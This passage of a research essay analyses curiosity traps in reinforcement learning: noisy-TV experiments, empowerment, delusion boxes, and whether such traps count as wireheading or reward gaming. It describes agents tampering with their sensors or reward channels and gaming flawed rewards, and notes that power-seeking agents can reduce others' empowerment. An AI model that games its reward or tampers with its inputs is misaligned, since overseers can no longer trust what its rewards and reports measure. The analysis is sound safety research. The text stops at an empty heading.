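In a deterministic environment, the two agents maximise the same quantity. A deterministic hypothesis has no entropy of its own, so all the surprise the agent expects comes from ignorance and counts as information gain. This is why the older agent could explore optimally in such environments. It is also why the repair needs hypotheses that allow random outcomes as well as a new utility. An information-seeker whose hypotheses are all deterministic would still be attracted to static, because each frame would rule out some of them.

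### AIXIjs and "Hooked on noise"

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small versions of these agents that run in a web browser. The agents move through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and sense only nearby walls and reward. One dispenser tile gives reward on three steps out of four. The agents plan six steps ahead by sampling simulated futures, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs, usually of 200 steps each.

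The "Hooked on noise" demonstration adds a tile next to the starting position that produces random observations. Both entropy-seeking agents stay there and stop exploring, while the information-seeking agent explores the maze normally. The result agrees with the theory, but Aslanides designed the trap to be irresistible by drawing the observations from a set so large that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would meet such a trap by chance.

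A second experiment shows that a weaker source of randomness can also trap agents. It had no noise tile, only the dispenser. In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to find the dispenser. After that, its payout was the only thing they couldn't predict. A three-in-four chance has 0.81 bits of entropy, less than a coin toss, but everything else had none, so the entropy-seekers stayed on the dispenser's tile. In the other version, the agents had separate beliefs about each tile.

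| Agent | Maze explored when only the dispenser's location is unknown | Maze explored with separate beliefs about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeking, using −ξ(e) | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeking, using −log ξ(e) | 65.9% | 72.7% |

The information-seeker's lead in the first version is partly accidental. After finding the dispenser it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it moved at random, which took it to some new tiles. The second version is a better test because the agent still had reasons to visit tiles it hadn't seen. The agent that uses −log ξ(e) scored low partly because its surprise has no upper limit. The planning method needs one, so Aslanides had to choose a limit arbitrarily, and the agent planned badly as a result.

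Aslanides also found that the entropy-seekers collected more task reward than an agent designed to maximise it. They had an advantage because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but in theory the reward-maximising agent should still have done at least as well. He considered a fault in the planner possible but unlikely, and left the result unexplained, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between the agents. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, report the same advantage for the information-seeker and stress that its size depends heavily on which hypotheses the agents start with.

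In another demonstration, one tile lets a reward-seeking agent modify its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶. The agent looks for the dispenser until this tile comes within its planning range of six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides ran the demonstration only with a reward-seeking agent, so it doesn't test whether a knowledge-seeker would ignore the tile.

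### Two routes to information gain

Deep-learning researchers arrived at much the same reward, and disagreement between models is a practical estimate of it. The entropy-seeker in front of the random tile has not mistaken noise for its own ignorance, though many of these researchers start from the idea that such an agent has. The agent with the alarm machine made no such mistake either.

Whether better estimates help an agent depends on what it maximises. They bring an agent that maximises information gain closer to the behaviour the theory prescribes, but they can worsen the noisy-TV trap for an agent that maximises surprise, because they help it find the noisiest source.

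The theoretical agent also has advantages that no trained network has. Its hypotheses include the true environment, it updates its beliefs exactly, and it has unlimited time to plan. Practical methods have trouble with these points. For example, ensembles of models failed when shown random photographs.

Even small worlds are too large for the exact calculation. Aslanides and colleagues point out that a 6-by-6 grid with two possible types of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store as separate hypotheses, so they had to restrict the agents to a few unknowns or treat each tile independently. Leike and Hutter show that, for a limited lifetime, a program can approximate both knowledge-seeking agents by producing provisional answers that eventually settle on a nearly optimal policy, but nobody running the program can tell how long that will take.

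In this theory, an agent can also explore without adding a weighted curiosity bonus to the task reward. BayesExp, which Lattimore proposed in 2013 and Aslanides describes, normally pursues the task, but switches to the information-seeking policy for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. A random tile that the agent already understands offers no information gain, so it cannot trigger the switch, however surprising its symbols are.

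## The view that control should be rewarded instead of knowledge

Once an information-seeking agent knows its environment, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, as in Aslanides's maze. Other researchers instead reward the agent for how much it can do from where it is, a reward that doesn't run out when learning ends.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure to replace the goals that designers otherwise write for each agent separately. They sum up the principle behind it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Their examples of specific goals are sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which gives its owner more options. Othello players also do better on average when they have more moves available. They suggest that evolution would benefit from such a measure too, because death gives a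 species too little feedback to shape its behaviour in every situation.

This is still a hypothesis about animals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accept in their later survey, also titled *Empowerment*, that the evidence for it is not conclusive. To use it as a reward for artificial agents, researchers only need to define it.

### What the definition counts

Counting an agent's actions is not enough, because different actions can have the same result. A reader can turn a page with either hand and see the same text. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent's own sensors register, so an agent with a hundred actions that all look the same afterwards has no control. Empowerment over n steps is

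E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

- Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what happens along the way.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent observes at the end of the sequence.
- I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) is the mutual information between the two, the number of bits that the final observation reveals about which sequence the agent carried out. It equals the uncertainty of the observation minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions.
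- p(aⁿ) gives each sequence a probability, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning these probabilities.

Because its formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Salge and colleagues show that if each action sequence has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

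Suppose n is 1, and an agent can be in one of three places.

| Place | What the agent can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In front of random static | The same mixture of random frames, whatever it does | 0 bits |
| In a room it must leave by one of two exits | Two distinguishable views | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| At a television whose remote selects one of eight channels, each with a fixed picture | Eight pictures | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |

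A frame of static may carry 1,000 bits of surprise, but knowing the agent's action removes none of that uncertainty, so the static adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. The agent therefore doesn't need to estimate noise in order to ignore it.

The television in Burda and colleagues' maze falls between the first and last rows, because its remote switched to a random channel. If the agent knows which picture is on, it can keep that picture or switch to a random one. With eight channels this choice is worth about 0.72 bits, because the random channel is sometimes the one already on. With more channels the value approaches 1 bit, the value of a single switch, but never exceeds it, however surprising the pictures are.

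In the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues describe, the agent's buttons determine the digit on the display, while the colour is random. The agent gets 1 bit of empowerment from the digit and none from the colour. That 1 bit is enough for empowerment-maximising policies to choose the display over finding out about the alarm.

Empowerment also keeps rewarding a television that the agent controls. Once the agent has learned all eight pictures, rewards for prediction error, learning progress and information gain are zero, but empowerment is still 3 bits. If the designer wanted the agent to explore, the television is a curiosity trap even though it has no noise.

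Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to leave a place it knows little about. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, useful for choosing among situations whose workings the agent already knows.

### Control and knowledge in simple worlds

Empowerment can guide an agent sensibly in such situations. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated it for an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still. The agent can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it is on the grid.

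A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. Death reduces empowerment to zero because all later actions have the same effect, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids death without a separate reward for survival.

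*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a trade-off between control, measured as empowerment, and plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Over the same stretch of time, the two cannot add up to more than a limit that depends on the numbers of possible actions and observations.

In their example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The light is random at the left end, whatever the mouse does, and completely under the mouse's control at the right end. The left end allows the most plasticity and the right end the most empowerment. An agent can alternate between the two, but it can't maximize both at once.

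This result is weaker than a conflict between control and knowledge would be, because an agent can have high plasticity without learning anything. An example is a mouse that responds to every flicker of the random light, which is a noisy TV.

### An agent that can write to its own sensor

If the agent on the grid can push the box but cannot see it, its empowerment falls back to 5.93 bits everywhere. A better sensor can therefore increase the agent's empowerment without changing its effect on the world. Klyubin and colleagues list changing the sensors as one way to maximise empowerment, and they tested this with simulated evolution.

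The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 points had the strongest signal. Sensors evolved for an agent at the centre gave it 4.32 bits over four steps, the most that 20 possible readings can carry. Sensors evolved for the most distant position gave 2.81 bits.

These sensors still had to measure a signal from outside the agent, but the definition of empowerment doesn't require this. Klyubin and colleagues mention a creature that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash its own eyes can see. Maximising empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

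Suppose the agent with the eight-channel remote plans ten steps ahead. It can choose among 8¹⁰ sequences of button presses, or 30 bits, which is the most empowerment any environment can give it. The television still provides only 3 bits, because the screen shows only the last channel selected. If the agent could write its last ten button presses directly to its own sensor, it would get all 30. Salge and colleagues describe such an agent, which senses every action it has taken. Its empowerment is at the maximum everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another.

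Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an agent even more direct control over its sensor, because the agent can program the box to display any image. With a screen of 1,000 black or white pixels, the agent would have 1,000 bits of empowerment at every step.

The knowledge-seeking agent declines to use the box because it already knows what its own program will show. That knowledge is an advantage for an agent that seeks control, because only effects it can predict count fully as control.

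Unlike a reward-seeker, which has to run a program in the box to benefit from it, an empowerment-seeker could get the maximum score just by keeping the box within reach, even if it left its observations unaltered. If the box stood in one place, the agent would stay near it. In Ring and Orseau's version, the box goes wherever the agent goes, so the score would be the same everywhere and would not guide the agent.

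No one in the literature seems to have made this comparison. None of Ring and Orseau's agents seeks control. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the delusion box as, in a sense, a formalisation of wireheading. Salge and colleagues attribute the case of an agent that senses its own actions to badly matched sensors and actions, and they recommend limiting both. They warn that a long planning horizon causes the same problem. For example, in a connected maze of 100 cells, an agent that can reach every cell within its planning horizon has log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment wherever it starts.

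### Learned estimates and skills

Calculating empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the calculation as notoriously computationally demanding. Even with only five actions to choose from, an agent has almost 10 million possible sequences of ten steps.

Mohamed and Rezende brought a cheaper method to deep reinforcement learning in 2015. The agent trains a network q to guess which action it took from the situation before and the observation after, and uses the guesses to calculate a variational bound, a quantity that training pushes up towards the true value:

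I(A; S′) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ p(a)]

Here s is the starting state, s′ the later observation, and p(a) the probability that the agent chooses action a. The formula also works for sequences of actions. Pathak and colleagues' inverse dynamics model also predicts actions, but they used it to select features, whereas in this method the accuracy of the prediction determines the reward.

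If the agent at the television picks each of the eight channels equally often, its reward depends on the probability the network gives to the correct button.

| Probability given to the right button | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The television and the agent's true empowerment are the same in every column. Only the network has improved, so this reward also depends on the learning state. Salge and colleagues note more generally that an agent working from its own world model can only estimate its empowerment, and that a poor model can distort the estimate.

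The control reward grows as the agent's network learns, whereas curiosity rewards shrink as the world model improves. An unfamiliar control panel with sixteen buttons, each with a distinct effect, would be worth 4 bits once the network had learned what the buttons do. Until then, the agent earns about 0 bits there, or less than 0 if the network's guesses are worse than chance. It already earns 3 bits at the familiar television. The reward can therefore keep the agent at the television even though the panel would give it more control.

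Skill discovery applies the idea to longer stretches of behaviour. At the start of a run, the agent draws a random label, such as a number from 1 to 8, and its policy receives the label as an extra input. A classifier predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is right. With eight labels, the agent learns eight recognisably different ways of behaving. *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019) also rewards variety in the actions within each skill.

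Unlike empowerment itself, this reward depends on what the agent actually does. But the label carries 3 bits whether the eight skills lead to eight corners of a building or to eight channels on the same television. If the channels are easier to reach and tell apart, the agent may never learn to cross the building. The classifier also introduces error, and Keller and colleagues suspect that learned estimates of mutual information work poorly with images.

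### Language models and the people they assist

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to measure how capable a language-model agent is. The measure is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, averaged over the states the agent reaches. A higher value means a higher expected task reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. Controlling eight television channels therefore indicates as much capability as controlling access to eight rooms only if tasks are as likely to involve the channels as the rooms.

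Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment can also harm others. Klyubin and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that anyone who doesn't know what to do should seek status, power, money and control. Salge and colleagues note that when agents share an environment, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Some recent work instead rewards an assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps.

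*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to writing code. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant on human-written text. At a given point in the text, the method selects the longest continuation to which a language model assigns an overall probability above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and every word had a probability of 0.95, the assistant would learn to supply 13 words and then stop. Predictable text reflects little choice by the writer, so the assistant writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person. Under certain assumptions, the probability gives an approximate upper bound on the continuation's empowerment.

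The assistant depends on the language model's estimate of what the person would write, though it doesn't have to infer what the person wants. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the person would have changed almost half of the continuations that barely pass a threshold of 0.5.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) studies a robot that assists a person. It measures the person's empowerment over T steps, letting the person react to what happens along the way and counting everything they observe instead of only the last observation. This empowerment cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions available to the person. The paper compares it with log₂ N, the uncertainty about which of N goals the person has, but the empowerment formula does not include the goals. A robot that maximised only this empowerment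 could therefore score as highly by giving the person an eight-channel remote as by unlocking eight doors, even if the person needed to get through one of them.

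## The case that a curiosity trap is wireheading

An agent with a delusion box and an agent with a noisy television can both trigger reward by pressing something, without doing what their designers wanted. No source found so far argues outright that watching the television is wireheading. Google's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions ways for a curious agent to "inflict self-surprise", but likens the result to procrastination. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television reward hacking, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a form of reward hacking.

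*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) comes nearest to making this case. Metoyer trained agents in small grid worlds with an intrinsic reward modelled on hunger. The agents earned reward by reducing three internal needs that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. When the task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without this action and 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer classes the reset as wireheading and compares it to the television in Burda and colleagues' maze, because the agent controls both and both provide intrinsic reward without helping with the task.

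The two failures have different causes, though. Metoyer's reward can't add up to more than 0.75 points per episode, because an agent can't relieve more need than it started with. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by pressing reset once or twice and then reaching the goal. The trained agents failed because they didn't learn to do this. A prediction-error reward has no such cap, so staying at the television can be the best policy.

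The case that a curiosity trap is wireheading therefore has to draw on works that mostly don't discuss curiosity, starting with a theory of how agents tamper with their rewards.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward an agent observes from the reward its designer intended:

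observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Here Sₜ is the state of the environment at time t, Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that time, and Θ* for the settings the designer wanted. The agent's actions may change Θₜ as well as the environment.

Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Such a goal can exist only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions through the event to a reward. Even with such a path, whether the goal exists depends on the probabilities and reward values.

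In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Walking past the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two special tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximiser is to set both values to +1 and collect everything.

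The designer in this example relies on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the tiles. Everitt and colleagues call these intended-RF conditions, where RF stands for reward function. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making such a condition fail.

An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself. A reward function usually works from observations, and the designer assumes that these are related in a certain way to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in that relation is acceptable, for example when the agent turns its head, but input tampering changes it beyond the range the designer intended. In a variant of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues also count the delusion box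 as input tampering, because it gives the agent complete control over what the reward function receives.

### The television in place of the box

The parts of the two set-ups correspond as follows.

| Reward-seeker with a delusion box | Curious agent with a television |
|---|---|
| The reward sensor | The world model's prediction error |
| The delusion box | The television |
| The program the agent puts in the box | The button that selects a random channel |
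| A reward of 1 at every step | An error of about 0.3 at every step |
| Success at the task, which the reward should track | Reducible ignorance, which the error should track |

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard calls the delusion box a "precise analogy" to the rat experiments for a reward-seeking agent. The rat's bar and the reward-seeker's program both raise the reward directly. A curious agent's TV remote does too, because the agent's reward is its prediction error.

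Ring and Orseau's surprise-seeking agent has no use for the delusion box, but a television with a random channel supplies it, on demand, with pictures it can't predict.

The box falsifies what the agent sees, whereas the television really does show static and the camera records it correctly. But Everitt and colleagues don't require the sensor to be faulty. They count it as tampering when an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, even though the camera still correctly records what is in front of it. Their criterion is the relation between the input and the features that matter for the task.

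The relevant feature for a curious agent is how much it has left to learn. In the two-room example, training can remove all of the error in the room but none of the error at the television. If the designer meant the error to measure how much the agent can still learn, pressing the remote control puts the agent in a situation where it doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues also mention that an agent has a reason not to tamper with its inputs if it shares its observations with the reward function, since it may need accurate observations for planning. This gives a curious agent with no other task little reason to hold back, because all it needs to know in front of the television is which button to press.

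### A reward function that contains the learner

The comparison so far concerns the inputs. A separate argument about the reward function itself applies to every curious agent, even one with no noisy TV.

1. A curiosity reward depends on the agent's learning state, so the function that turns an event into a reward contains the world model and changes whenever the model does.
2. The world model trains on what the agent observes, and the agent's actions determine much of what it observes.
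3. The agent therefore influences its own reward function in normal operation. It doesn't have to find a bug or break into its own memory.
4. Some courses of action bring more reward than others because of how they leave the model, and the most rewarding ones may teach the agent nothing useful.
5. An agent that takes such a course raises its reward by influencing what produces it, without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. That is wireheading.

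The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. In the two-room example, spending the fourth time step in the room earns the agent 0.125 if it spent the first three there, but 1 if it spent them at the television. The room is the same in both cases, but the agent's earlier choices have changed the agent's reward function.

The learning state Mₜ takes the place of the settings Θₜ in the notation of Everitt and colleagues. Their model includes a rule for how the settings change at each step, given the state and the agent's action, and training the world model is one such rule. The agent in the grid world has to walk to a special tile to change its reward function, while a curious agent changes its own by looking around, since what it sees trains its world model.

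One could also treat the world model as a memory that a fixed reward function takes as input. Metoyer treats the three needs this way, and so classifies the reset action as tampering with an input. This changes the name of the problem, but the agent's actions still affect its later rewards through its learning state.

If a curiosity trap is wireheading, the usual remedy for wireheading isn't available. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends better-specified rewards against ordinary reward hacking, but for wireheading it recommends architectures in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. A curious agent must have some control over its reward signal because it chooses what to learn about.

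### Why Hibbard's repair does not carry over

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes his own remedy for agents that deceive themselves. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from that model. The designer can't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so the utility function starts as a description that the agent matches to the model. In one example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Covering its eyes would not help this agent, because it would not expect that to improve John Smith's health.

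Hibbard describes an environment with three on/off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value on 1% of steps. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite what it sees, and gets 1 point whenever its action matches the third. An agent that has learned the rule and keeps watching can get the hidden variable right every time. If it overwrites its view, its accuracy soon drops to 99% and then drifts towards chance, so it doesn't overwrite it. Hibbard notes that this protection depends on the random errors, because an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would no longer need to watch.

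Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish optimising the state of the world from optimising the evidence about it. A sufficiently intelligent chess program that maximises a reward signal would make its sensors report a win, whereas one with a utility function over the state would try to win on the board.

Prediction error is also evidence, in this case of how well the world model fits the world. But Hibbard's method requires something in the modelled environment that fits the designer's description, such as John Smith. The agent can't find the model's accuracy there, because the model doesn't contain a second, correct copy of the world to compare itself with. The agent can only test the model against further observations, so it again relies on the evidence that Hibbard wanted to avoid.

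Hibbard's design also assumes that the agent has already got past any curiosity traps. The agent needs a separate training utility function to make it explore until its model is good enough, and then it switches to the utility function that protects it from self-delusion. If it has to keep learning, as Hibbard expects in many real settings, it mixes the two functions or alternates between them. His proof that the agent will not overwrite its observations covers only the second function, and a curiosity reward would be a natural choice for the first.

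Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of the repair in which the reward function reads the agent's beliefs. If the model that forms those beliefs changes, the reward function can misread them. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which would reverse what the agent pursues. An agent that plans for such changes may therefore have an incentive to preserve its present model, while one designed to ignore them has no reason to influence the model at all. Either design would suit an agent that collects diamonds, but a curious agent needs a reason to change its model.

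### Which part of the agent the trap reaches

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) collects the problems that embedded agents face. Everitt and colleagues count reward tampering as one of them, because people usually think of the reward process as part of the agent. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives a finer classification. It starts from AIXI, whose actions affect only the environment, and adds arrows from the actions to six parts of the agent. The paper doesn't discuss curiosity, but each part has a counterpart in a curious agent.

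| Part the agent takes over | What this would mean for a curious agent |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Overwriting the number that records the prediction error |
| The reward function | Rewriting the formula that turns the error into a reward |
| The observation | Replacing the camera's picture with random pixels |
| The process that produces observations | Altering the camera so that every scene looks like static |
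| The agent's beliefs | Editing a stored prediction to make it wrong |
| The rule that updates beliefs | Sabotaging the world model's training so that errors never shrink |

Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four kinds in AIXIjs but did not test the two that involve beliefs. A tile gave the agent access to the part in question, and agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile.

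A curiosity trap comes closest to the last row, because a world model's parameters determine what the agent expects after each observation, and the agent's choices determine how those parameters change. But the agent in front of the television can change them only indirectly, by changing the screen, which changes the observation, which then changes the model. By Majha and colleagues' definition, an agent that acts only on the state of the environment doesn't wirehead, so the trapped agent doesn't either.

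Majha and colleagues find it unclear whether updating beliefs by Bayes' rule prevents an agent's actions from corrupting them, since a capable agent might still edit the memory where it stores them. A defender of the wireheading view could answer that choosing the data achieves the same end as editing the memory, only more slowly. That answer works only if influencing the model through ordinary observations counts as tampering.

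### From influence to tampering

This fifth step of the numbered argument is the weakest. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, influence on a reward function counts as tampering only if it causes one of the designer's conditions to fail. The designer of a curious agent expects the agent to choose its own data and the world model to learn from that data. When the agent watches static, the training, the error calculation and the reward formula all work as planned.

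The designer could add a condition that the agent must stay away from irreducible noise, which would make watching the television tampering by definition. But a designer could turn any unwanted behaviour into tampering in the same way, and the word would no longer identify a distinct kind of failure. Everitt and colleagues accept that whether an agent tampers depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the agent and its environment. They leave instrumental goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work.

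One way to test the step is to apply their own repair for function tampering to the curious agent in the two-room example. Under this design, which they credit to Schmidhuber, an agent scores all future events with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function it will have later. Suppose the agent's world model has already reached the noise floor at the television. With its present model, the agent expects an error of 1 at every future step in the other room, so it goes there. After two visits it expects only 0.25 there, which is less than the television's 0.3, so it moves to the television for good. The agent is still trapped, even though it has no incentive to change its reward function.

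## The case that a curiosity trap is ordinary reward gaming

An agent with no incentive to change its reward function can still stay at the television, so the fault may lie in what the function rewards. On this view, the television is part of the environment, and the agent computes the prediction error exactly as specified, but the designer chose the wrong quantity to reward.

The standard example of rewarding the wrong thing is a boat-racing game. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells the case of an agent that earned reward for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The score counter worked correctly. The designers wanted the boat to race well, but they rewarded it for hitting targets, which boats normally do in the course of a race.

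Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Rewarding prediction error does this, because the designer wants a better world model and large errors often show where the model can improve. *BAMDP Shaping* describes the mistake as one about the value of information, since watching the television has no information value but produces the highest prediction error.

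The agent has no way to recognize any of this as cheating. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a flaw in the reward is, from the agent's point of view, "simply how the environment works".

### Static, a remote control and a scrambled camera

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into gaming, which exploits a flawed reward function, and tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Whether a noisy TV counts as gaming or tampering depends on how the noise reaches the agent.

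An agent that watches leaves in a breeze, or a screen of static it can't control, changes only where it is looking, so this is reward gaming at most. Pathak and colleagues attribute the trap to the agent being unaware that some things can't be modelled.

An agent with a remote control produces the input that earns its reward, which seems closer to tampering, but the boat also does this when it steers into a target. Leike and colleagues count it as gaming even when an agent works out how to create misleading inputs in its environment, as long as it does not tamper with the reward model. A random channel is a crude example of such an input.

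At the television, the curious agent has found a place where prediction error never measured what it had left to learn, no matter who changes the channel. A defender of the wireheading view could answer that the agent breaks the link between the two, but that better describes an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens, which spoils a measurement that used to be accurate.

A switch that makes the agent's own camera send random pixels is different, because the camera showed the room correctly until the agent pressed the switch. Leike and colleagues classify interference with the observations that determine the reward as tampering, citing Ring and Orseau's delusion box as the example. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* also links wireheading to tampering with the observation channel.

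Leike and colleagues recommend a more accurate reward model against gaming, and more secure software and hardware against tampering. The remedy for gaming works on the scrambled camera. If the designer subtracts the noise floor from the prediction error, random pixels yield no reward on average, whether they come from a screen or a broken camera, and nobody has to lock the switch. Other repairs also change only what the agent is rewarded for. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one that compares the world model's error with that of a slowly updated copy, so that the agent prefers situations where the model is improving.

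If the agent can overwrite the number that records its error, that number still has to be protected from the agent. The reward-changing tile in Aslanides's maze allows this kind of tampering, and a better measure of ignorance would not make the tile less attractive.

It is often unclear which case an experiment is testing. In the grid worlds of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, one action put random numbers in the agent's view. This could represent a television or a faulty camera, and the agent's data would be the same.

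Researchers have also changed how they label these cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes an agent that gets reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent walks into a bucket, all the plants look watered. The 2017 paper classifies this as reward gaming, along with a version of the boat race, but also compares it to the delusion box. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the same environments and keeps the boat race under gaming, but labels the tomato case as observation or reward tampering.

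### One formula for both failures

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat race and wireheading as the same mathematical problem:

observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

The true reward is what the designer meant to give, and the corruption function Cₛ maps it to the reward the agent observes. The two rewards are equal in most states. Cₛ maps a true reward of 0 to a high observed reward in the lagoon, and also in a state where an agent has hijacked its reward channel. For the curious agent at the television, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 0.3.

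In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee that it will lose less than half as much true reward as in the worst possible case. Agents can do better if they also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance from a person who evaluates the state in the lab.

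In a test on a grid of 25 tiles, goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. It observed an average reward of 0.92 per step, while its true reward averaged 0.009. This kind of Q-learning does not plan or model how the reward arises, so an agent can get stuck on a corrupt reward without scheming to obtain it.

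A method called quantilisation raised the true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. This works when good states outnumber corrupt ones. It would probably help a curious agent much less, because a room, unlike the goal tiles, loses value on every visit. In the two-room example, only the television still gives 0.3 points after two visits to the room.

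### Reinforcement without a plan

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more general argument about trained agents. Many people expect a capable agent to end up pursuing its reward signal. Turner replies that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not have anything to do with reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, each action changes the policy as follows:

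change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, and the gradient is the direction that would raise this probability fastest. The reward only scales the step, so the policy doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Suppose an agent happens to press the remote control and is rewarded because its world model makes a large error. The policy update makes the agent more likely to press the button the next time it sees the screen. After thousands of updates, the agent presses it constantly. The policy may contain only a link between seeing the screen and pressing the button, though an observer might conclude that the agent wants to be surprised.

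Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, would eventually send an agent across the world to get the drug. Real agents don't try everything, and a reward they have never received cannot have shaped them.

Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which maximises reward by construction. The exception also covers Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which plans its use of the delusion box. In 2023 Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy directly without planning through a model. PPO, which Burda and colleagues used for their curious agents, is one of these methods. The argument does not cover the planning agents of Caron and colleagues.

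One reassuring argument in the essay doesn't apply to curious agents. Turner expects an agent that has learned to put trash away to avoid a button that triggers reward, because pressing it would eventually make the agent stop caring about trash. An agent trained on prediction error alone may have no earlier goal to protect. Turner accepts that an agent that presses the button early, while exploring, would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach at first. In Burda and colleagues' maze, changing the channel was one of five actions, so an agent acting at random would do it about once every five steps.

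### Replies to Turner

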